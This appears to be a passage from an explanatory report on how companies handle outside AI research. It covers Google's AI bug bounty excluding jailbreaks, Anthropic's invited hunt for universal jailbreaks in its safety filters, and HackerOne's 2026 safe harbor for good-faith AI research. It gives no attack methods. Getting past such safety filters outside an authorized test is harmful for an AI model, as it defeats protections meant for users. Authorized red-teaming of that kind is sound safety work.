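Other companies make similar distinctions. When Google opened a bounty for AI flaws in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the product's feedback tools. In May 2025, Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in its safety filters. Jailbreaks therefore tend to qualify for a bounty only when the company has chosen the testers and the forbidden questions.

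In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a safe harbor for good-faith AI research that any company can adopt. The safe harbor resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company that adopts such a statement treats the research as authorized and protects it from the company's own legal action. HackerOne has separate statements for security research and AI research, which helps with findings, such as bias, that might not qualify as security flaws. HackerOne also sells bug bounty services, so it benefits when more companies invite outside testing.

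A safe harbor binds only the companies that adopt it. If the shop adopts HackerOne's statement but Anthropic hasn't authorized the test, the tester could still lose access to Claude.
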